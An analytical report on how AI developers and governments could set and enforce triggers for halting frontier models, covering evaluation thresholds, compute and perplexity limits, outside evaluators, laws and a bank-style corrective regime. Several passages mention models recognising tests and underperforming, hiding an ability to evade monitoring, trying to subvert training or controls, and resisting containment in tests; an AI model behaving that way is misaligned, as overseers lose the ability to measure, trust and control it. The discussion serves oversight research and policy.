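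These trials need many participants. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, 8 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 4 of 20 succeed without it. The success rate is 20 percentage points higher with the model, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +48 points, so the model might have made no difference. With 100 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to about +8 to +32 points. Experts would still have to judge whether success in the simulation meant success with a real weapon.

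A threshold described in words can't be a fully automatic trigger, because someone has to decide whether a model has crossed it, even if the policy specifies exactly what must happen next. A threshold set at a test score avoids this, but it may miss the danger that the words describe. Developers have tended to keep thresholds described in words and rely more on judgement as the tests become less informative. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic had been right to release that model but that its process for making such decisions "is breaking down".

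### The "cannot rule out" standard

A policy has to specify what happens when the evidence is unclear. It can require a response only once the developer has shown that a model is dangerous, or it can require one unless the developer shows that the model is not dangerous. Anthropic adopted the second, stricter standard in 2024, and OpenAI acted on a similar one when it slowed Astra before confirming that the model was Critical.

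The choice matters most for models near the threshold. Suppose a model is dangerous above 100 on some scale, and a test's result has a typical error of 5 (one standard deviation). One rule halts a model only if it scores above 110, which makes it very likely to be dangerous. The other halts it unless it scores below 90, which makes it very likely to be safe. Assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution, the chances of a halt are:

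| True ability | Halt only if shown to be dangerous | Halt unless shown to be safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85 (safe) | About 0% | 16% |
| 95 (safe) | 0.1% | 84% |
| 105 (dangerous) | 16% | 99.9% |
| 115 (dangerous) | 84% | About 100% |

The "cannot rule out" rule halts almost every dangerous model, but also most safe models close to the danger threshold. If models gain a point a month, this rule typically triggers a halt ten months before they become dangerous, while the other rule triggers one ten months after. Halving the test's error would shorten both gaps to five months.

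Another advantage of the stricter rule is that it gives developers a reason to pay for better tests, because those with poor tests have to halt early. The looser rule lets them continue for longer.

A developer can never rule a danger out completely, so the standard also needs a stated level of confidence. Without one, the developer can decide each time how much doubt to accept. Because the standard produces so many false alarms, it is easier to sustain if the first response causes little disruption. Anthropic could apply it to Claude Opus 4 with little difficulty because the required safeguards were ready. If every uncertain result required a ten-month halt, the company would have a strong reason to rewrite the policy.

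### What METR could check at Anthropic

A bank's trigger compares one ratio with a fixed threshold. The nearest equivalent for Anthropic's models is an argument the company published in August 2026 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of mid-July. The argument runs to 186 pages, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

METR reviewed that conclusion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing.

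METR thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, mainly because the company's models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

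This is only mild reassurance. An argument that models are safe because they can't do much gets weaker as models become more capable. If a method might rate the risk "low" even when it is high, a "low" rating gives a developer little help in deciding whether to halt. An outsider who read only the public version would have had even less information.

METR had much better access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but called it "plausible" that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under a strict "cannot rule out" rule, that would be enough to set off the trigger.

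METR remained uncertain even with more access. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

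The reviews were also late. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that Anthropic's report covered events only up to 15 July. METR's verdicts therefore came 97 and 113 days after that date. Banks, by comparison, report on each quarter within about a month. A three-month delay is tolerable for checking whether a company's methods are sound, but too long for deciding whether to halt a particular model.

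### Training compute

Training compute is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. It is the only measure here that a developer can know before training begins, so a limit on it could prevent a dangerous model from being created. Measuring it doesn't require testing the model's abilities, so a model can't lower it by performing badly.

But training compute doesn't measure what a model can do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent gains in capability. He also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the number that California's Senate Bill 53 uses to define a frontier model. A halt triggered at that threshold would have missed those models, including some that advanced the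 frontier.

If developers needed only a third as much compute each year to get the same results (an invented rate), a fixed compute limit would allow models that would originally have needed three times the limit after one year and nine times after two. A regulator could keep lowering the limit, but it would need to know how quickly methods were improving, and developers keep much of that secret. Developers could also dispute which calculations count as training a particular model, especially if it builds on earlier ones.

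*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. In the paper's example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. A company could game this limit by labelling capability research as something else. The paper concludes that basic record-keeping would not withstand such gaming, but that stronger audits could hold the error to about 6%. The measure would be useful for checking that a company had slowed down, but it wouldn't show when a model had become dangerous.

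### OpenAI's perplexity measure

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better: log-perplexity is 0.92 if *p* is always 40% and 0.69 if *p* is always 50%.

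In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argues that modern AI gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large amount of text. He proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

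Log-perplexity has advantages as a trigger. It is continuous, so it doesn't hit a ceiling the way ExploitBench did, and a developer can track it throughout pretraining. OpenAI also published its figures for 13 models, measured on the same private set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. A limit set 0.05 below the best current model would have been more than two years away at the old rate, but is about four months away at the new one.

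The main weakness is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn much of their skill at science and programming. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on a capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
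| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

Companies' figures aren't directly comparable either. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total −ln(*p*) of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their averages per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and the second appears to have reached Pachocki's window. Davidmanheim warns that a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than they are, because they use more tokens per word. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but developers would also need to measure their models on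 the same text.

A developer could game a perplexity limit by choosing unrepresentative test text or by changing how it trains and formats its models. It could also comply honestly with the limit and put its effort into reinforcement learning instead. According to oaoage, Kaplan worries that reinforcement learning could be the more dangerous way to make progress.

Perplexity also lacks the direct link to harm that a capital ratio has. A bank with no capital can't, by definition, repay everyone. A log-perplexity of 0.69 doesn't show whether a model can build a weapon, so developers would have to set the limit by extrapolating from earlier models.

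### Anthropic's mix of measures

Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity trend in reply, but argued for using several measures together, covering a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its compute.

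These measures are closer to the dangers that developers worry about, but they bring back the problems of evaluations. A company can raise or lower a general capability score through its choice of benchmarks and how hard it trains for them. A model that recognises a test may hide its ability to evade monitoring. Estimates of how much AI speeds up research depend on what would have happened without it, which is partly why METR found the evidence at Anthropic hard to interpret. A company that wanted to avoid a halt could understate the speedup by choosing a high estimate of how fast people would have worked without AI.

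Combining measures can help a lot if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three measures detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, independently of the others:

| The developer halts if | Dangerous models halted | Safe models halted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any measure sounds an alarm | 99.9% | 27.1% |
| At least two do | 97.2% | 2.8% |
| All three do | 72.9% | 0.1% |

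Requiring two alarms looks best here, but real measures won't be fully independent. A model that recognises tests could underperform on several at once, and a company under pressure could interpret all the results leniently. Developers would also need to decide beforehand how to combine the results. Otherwise, they could give the most weight to whichever measure let them continue.

Compute and perplexity are therefore more useful for deciding when to test than for deciding when to begin a long halt. Either could trigger a short pause for capability tests at fixed points during training, much as Anthropic's first policy required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute. A false alarm would lead to days or weeks of testing, and the developer wouldn't need to know in advance which dangerous ability would appear at which level of compute or perplexity.

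## Who could force a developer to halt?

A developer's board can halt a model, and so can a government with the right legal powers. But as of December 2026, no American or European law requires a halt when a model reaches a fixed level of ability. The laws mostly require developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. Outside evaluators now work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they can only report what they find.

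### Boards, trustees and staff

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest internal power to stop a release. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, written around the time of its o1 model, gave the committee and the full board authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Since OpenAI restructured in 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit that controls the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, and the company must consider only its mission in safety decisions. Under OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own thresholds would allow it, but the agreements are less clear about whether it can halt training.

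The committee relies on company leaders to brief it about test results, so it may not hear about a problem they have overlooked or played down.

OpenAI's board also has reason to doubt how much it can do with its legal powers. In November 2023 it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Halting one model would upset staff much less than removing the chief executive, but many employees own shares, so a long halt would also cost them money.

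At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees can't directly hold company stock. The trust must approve some Risk Reports and can request outside reviews, but it can't order a halt. If Amodei refused to stop a model, the trust would have to persuade the directors to overrule him or elect new ones. This might work in a dispute that lasted months, but would be too slow to stop a release a week away.

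Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have no formal power over models, but neither company can train one without them. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

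Anthropic announced its six-week pretraining delay six days later. Staff doubts may have contributed, but there is no public evidence that they did. Employees would find it hard to organise a refusal to work if they disagreed about whether to fix a model or stop training it. California's Senate Bill 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities, but it doesn't give them a right to stop work on the model.

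### Evaluators who can report but not stop

When Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, he cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. METR began work at Anthropic on those terms in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

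Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, because METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges also noted that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. METR has still published findings that Anthropic must have disliked, and it had the right to disclose when Anthropic removed evidence from its report. This record is fairly reassuring about METR's honesty, but Gyges is right that it lacks power. A bank examiner can't close a bank alone either, but the examiner works for an agency that can, and METR does not.

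OpenAI signed up four assessors in November:

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their training or controls | Six people for four months | It can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
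| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks with a handful of models | It can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working with OpenAI's staff | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Altman had also promised employee-like access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought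 the company had chosen credible partners but had not kept Altman's promise.

The restriction on internal-only models is serious because the model closest to a threshold will usually be one the company hasn't released. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, so people who can stop a release will receive an outsider's evidence, although they don't have to act on it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such programmes may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions.

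### What the laws require

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Does it require a halt? | No | No | Under the code, a developer may not proceed while it judges the risk unacceptable; the European Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model |
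| Can the developer rewrite its policy? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, but it must inform the EU's AI Office and still meet the Act's requirements |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. They must also follow the framework, report serious incidents and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fines. The maximum fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter sales rate, so the publicity would probably hurt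 the company more.

The law may not cover OpenAI's promise to halt. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Californian and European laws, but the promise is in a separate document, the *Preparedness Framework*. If OpenAI broke the promise, a court might have to decide whether it had also violated the governance framework. OpenAI can change both documents, and it expects to update the governance framework as its processes change.

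New York's legislature went further in June 2025, passing a bill that would have banned releasing a model if this created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The amended law does create an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks.

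The EU has the strongest powers. Its AI Act imposes extra safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, so the Act should cover many of the Anthropic models that California's law misses. The European Commission can demand information, test a model itself, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. But the code of practice is voluntary, Meta refused to sign it, and each company that signs writes its own definition of acceptable risk. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market. OpenAI applies its legal risk process to models it has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

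A fine of 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million. At October's rate of $80 billion a year, the fine would be $2.4 billion, less than half of the $5.4 billion that the company might lose in one quarter without growth. The power to withdraw a model is a greater threat because the developer could lose all its European sales of that model for as long as the order lasted.

### When Washington held models back

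The US government has already stopped leading models without a law written for that purpose. In May 2026, it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. It then used export controls to make Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks, and OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6.

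Export controls are a stronger threat than California's fines because people who deliberately violate them can go to prison. They also required no new institution. But they govern who gets access to a technology, so they suit a halt in release better than a halt in training. Officials could also restrict one model without showing that it had crossed a published line, and leave a similar one alone.

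In August the government and the largest developers agreed on a voluntary framework for official reviews of frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller companies were unhappy that its rules were secret. Secret rules are harder to game, but a developer can't prepare safeguards for a threshold it doesn't know about. The public also can't tell whether officials have enforced the threshold or quietly let a model pass.

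On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). The companies voluntarily committed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). They also promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

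Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding. Even if it did, a company could pass every audit and continue with a dangerous model unless the rules also specified what must happen after a bad result.

### Proposals for binding limits

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing of AI models, including his own company's, for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give an agency authority to block risky models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would also require a risk report at least every six months, and evaluators would be rated and assigned so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient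 one.

In his November essay, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models.
- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators employee-like access.
- After training a much more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
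- The government would pace the frontier. Amodei wants it to be able to block the release, internal use or training of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that guards against arbitrary decisions.

He also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they complied with the rules (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

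The waiting period is the most automatic of the five, because it would apply to a model even if no test had found anything wrong. But it would slow progress less than its length suggests, since researchers could keep working with older models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave estimates from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress:

| Measure | Estimated delay to dangerous or highly automated AI |
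| --- | --- |
| 60 to 90 days' wait after every improved model | About 2 months until AI fully automates AI research; 3.5 to 5 months until it automates nearly all white-collar work |
| 14 days' wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks, respectively |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days, probably a slight underestimate |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The low figure for the pretraining delay makes sense because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. That figure suggests that the longest training halt any developer has announced will barely delay dangerous abilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day wait inadequate. Even if each of the next six generations of models had to wait two weeks, the total would be only 84 days.

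On the day that Amodei published his essay, OpenAI proposed shared standards for all developers. The standards would set evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and would require a developer to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described this as a call for AI companies to agree on the limits among themselves. The education writer Stephen Downes thought the proposal amounted to having no limits.

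A shared threshold would help by removing the advantage a company gets from setting a looser one than its rivals. But if the limit can "evolve", somebody other than the developers needs to decide when it changes. Otherwise the developers could raise it together whenever their models approached it, as Anthropic and Google DeepMind each loosened their own policies.

### Could developers agree to pause together?

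In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a way for one company's test result to pause work at several companies. If a model fails a set of tests for dangerous abilities, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work too. They analyse the danger, put precautions in place, and resume only when they meet agreed safety conditions. Because its rivals would also have to pause, the developer would lose less ground to them and have less reason to hide a bad result.

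Alaga and Schuett considered four ways to arrange a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor and let it decide when they pause, or follow a law that requires a pause. The voluntary arrangement is the easiest both to start and to abandon.

An agreement among developers would be more likely to hold, but it might be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade, and a promise by the leading companies to withhold better products could look like one. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 an engineers' association argued that it had to discourage competitive bidding to protect public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. A shared auditor wouldn't remove the problem, since the companies would still have agreed to obey the auditor.

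Companies still have lawful ways to pause, so the antitrust risk is smaller than it first appears. A company may decide on its own to pause after reading a rival's published test results, as long as it hasn't agreed with the rival to do so. Companies may also lobby together for a law that would make them all stop. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve some voluntary agreements between competitors and give them a defence against antitrust claims. Antitrust law therefore gives companies a good reason to involve the government, but it doesn't justify refusing to coordinate at all.

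### What an AI version of prompt corrective action would need

| Part of the bank regime | Equivalent for AI in December 2026 | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A common measure | Each developer chooses its own tests; OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested shared measurements | Proposed |
| A minimum threshold fixed in law | SB 53 lets each developer set its own | Missing |
| Regular reports and examiners with access | Some reporting to California; evaluators by contract; the European Commission can test models | Partly exists |
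| Steps that become harsher as danger grows | Some developers' own policies | Missing in law |
| An outside authority that can stop the activity | US export controls and EU powers for access and release; little for training | Partly exists |
| A deadline for the authority to act | None | Missing |
| A second body that must approve any delay | None outside the companies | Missing |
| An independent review after a costly failure | Incident reports, but no general requirement for an independent review | Mostly missing |

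The order in which a government filled in the missing rows would matter. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised OpenAI's own plan for federal regulation because it listed obligations that had to be introduced in sequence, without stating their prerequisites. For example, an agency can't enforce a threshold for cyberattacks until it has a test, staff who can run it, and access to the model before release.

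The steps for cyberattacks might work as follows (the numbers are only illustrations):

- **At a warning level**, the developer tells the agency within three days, and outside testers begin work. The developer may use the model only in isolated environments.
- **At a higher level**, the developer may not release the model or use it in research until the agency accepts its safeguards.
- **At the highest level**, the developer also stops further training within a day, except for work that makes the model safer. It may resume only with the agency's written permission, which expires after 90 days and requires a second body's agreement.

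Choosing the second body is difficult because no public body has a financial stake in AI accidents like the FDIC's in bank failures. Congress could create one by setting up a fund through which developers share the cost of a major accident. American nuclear operators already share costs this way, and each can owe more than $150 million per reactor after an accident at another operator's plant. The fund would give careful AI developers a financial reason to report a careless one, and its manager could hold the power to refuse a delay. It couldn't cover the worst catastrophes, but it would only need to be large enough for its members to care about smaller accidents.

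### Capture, foreign rivals and open models

Large companies could shape rules like these to suit themselves. They can afford evaluators and lawyers that a small competitor can't, and they were present when the government agreed on its private framework. A rule can spare most small companies by applying only to models near a danger threshold, which few of them can build. It is harder to stop large companies from influencing the threshold itself, as thrifts did when they helped write the law on their own supervision. Publishing the thresholds and assigning evaluators would help, as would funding the agency from a fixed levy that the industry can't easily cut.

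Foreign competition is a better reason to keep a halt short than to avoid halting at all. Mowshowitz says Amodei thinks the US is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions, and can slow China further by restricting its access to chips. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

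They disagree mainly about how long it would take to make very capable AI safe. If the safeguards take three months to build, an American rule can work by itself. If they take five years, a rule that kept American models halted would eventually leave China ahead, unless China agreed to stop too. A domestic law could allow for both possibilities by requiring the agency to start negotiations when a halt passed a certain length, instead of letting the halt lapse.

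Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to control. A government can make a company turn off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The threshold for publishing weights should therefore be stricter, and developers have to test a model before publishing it. Even these rules wouldn't bind a foreign developer. If open models reach an ability six months after the best closed ones, holding back a closed model gives defenders only about six months to prepare. That time can still be useful, particularly against cyberattacks, because software makers can use it to fix flaws. It is less useful against a biological threat that would take years to prepare for.

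### Would the regulator wait too?

A regulator might leave a dangerous model running for the same reasons that bank supervisors left insolvent thrifts open. The US government wants to stay ahead of China and uses AI in its own work, so a halt would harm its own interests. California's attorney general would have to act against some of the state's most important employers. The European Commission could anger businesses if it withdrew a model they relied on.

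Lifland accepts that officials would have to make contested judgements about when to block a model, because the science of measuring risk is still poor. He supports giving them that power anyway, since companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interests against their own. The record of prompt corrective action offers some support for this, because supervisors with a fixed closing rule still waited to close banks, but for less time than those without one.

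Congress could also let outsiders enforce the regulator's duties, which the bank law largely doesn't do. The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue the Environmental Protection Agency if it doesn't take a step the law requires. A similar right for AI would work only if the law specified the step and the deadline. A court can easily tell whether an agency has ruled on a halted model within 30 days, but it would struggle to decide whether the agency had been too optimistic about a test.
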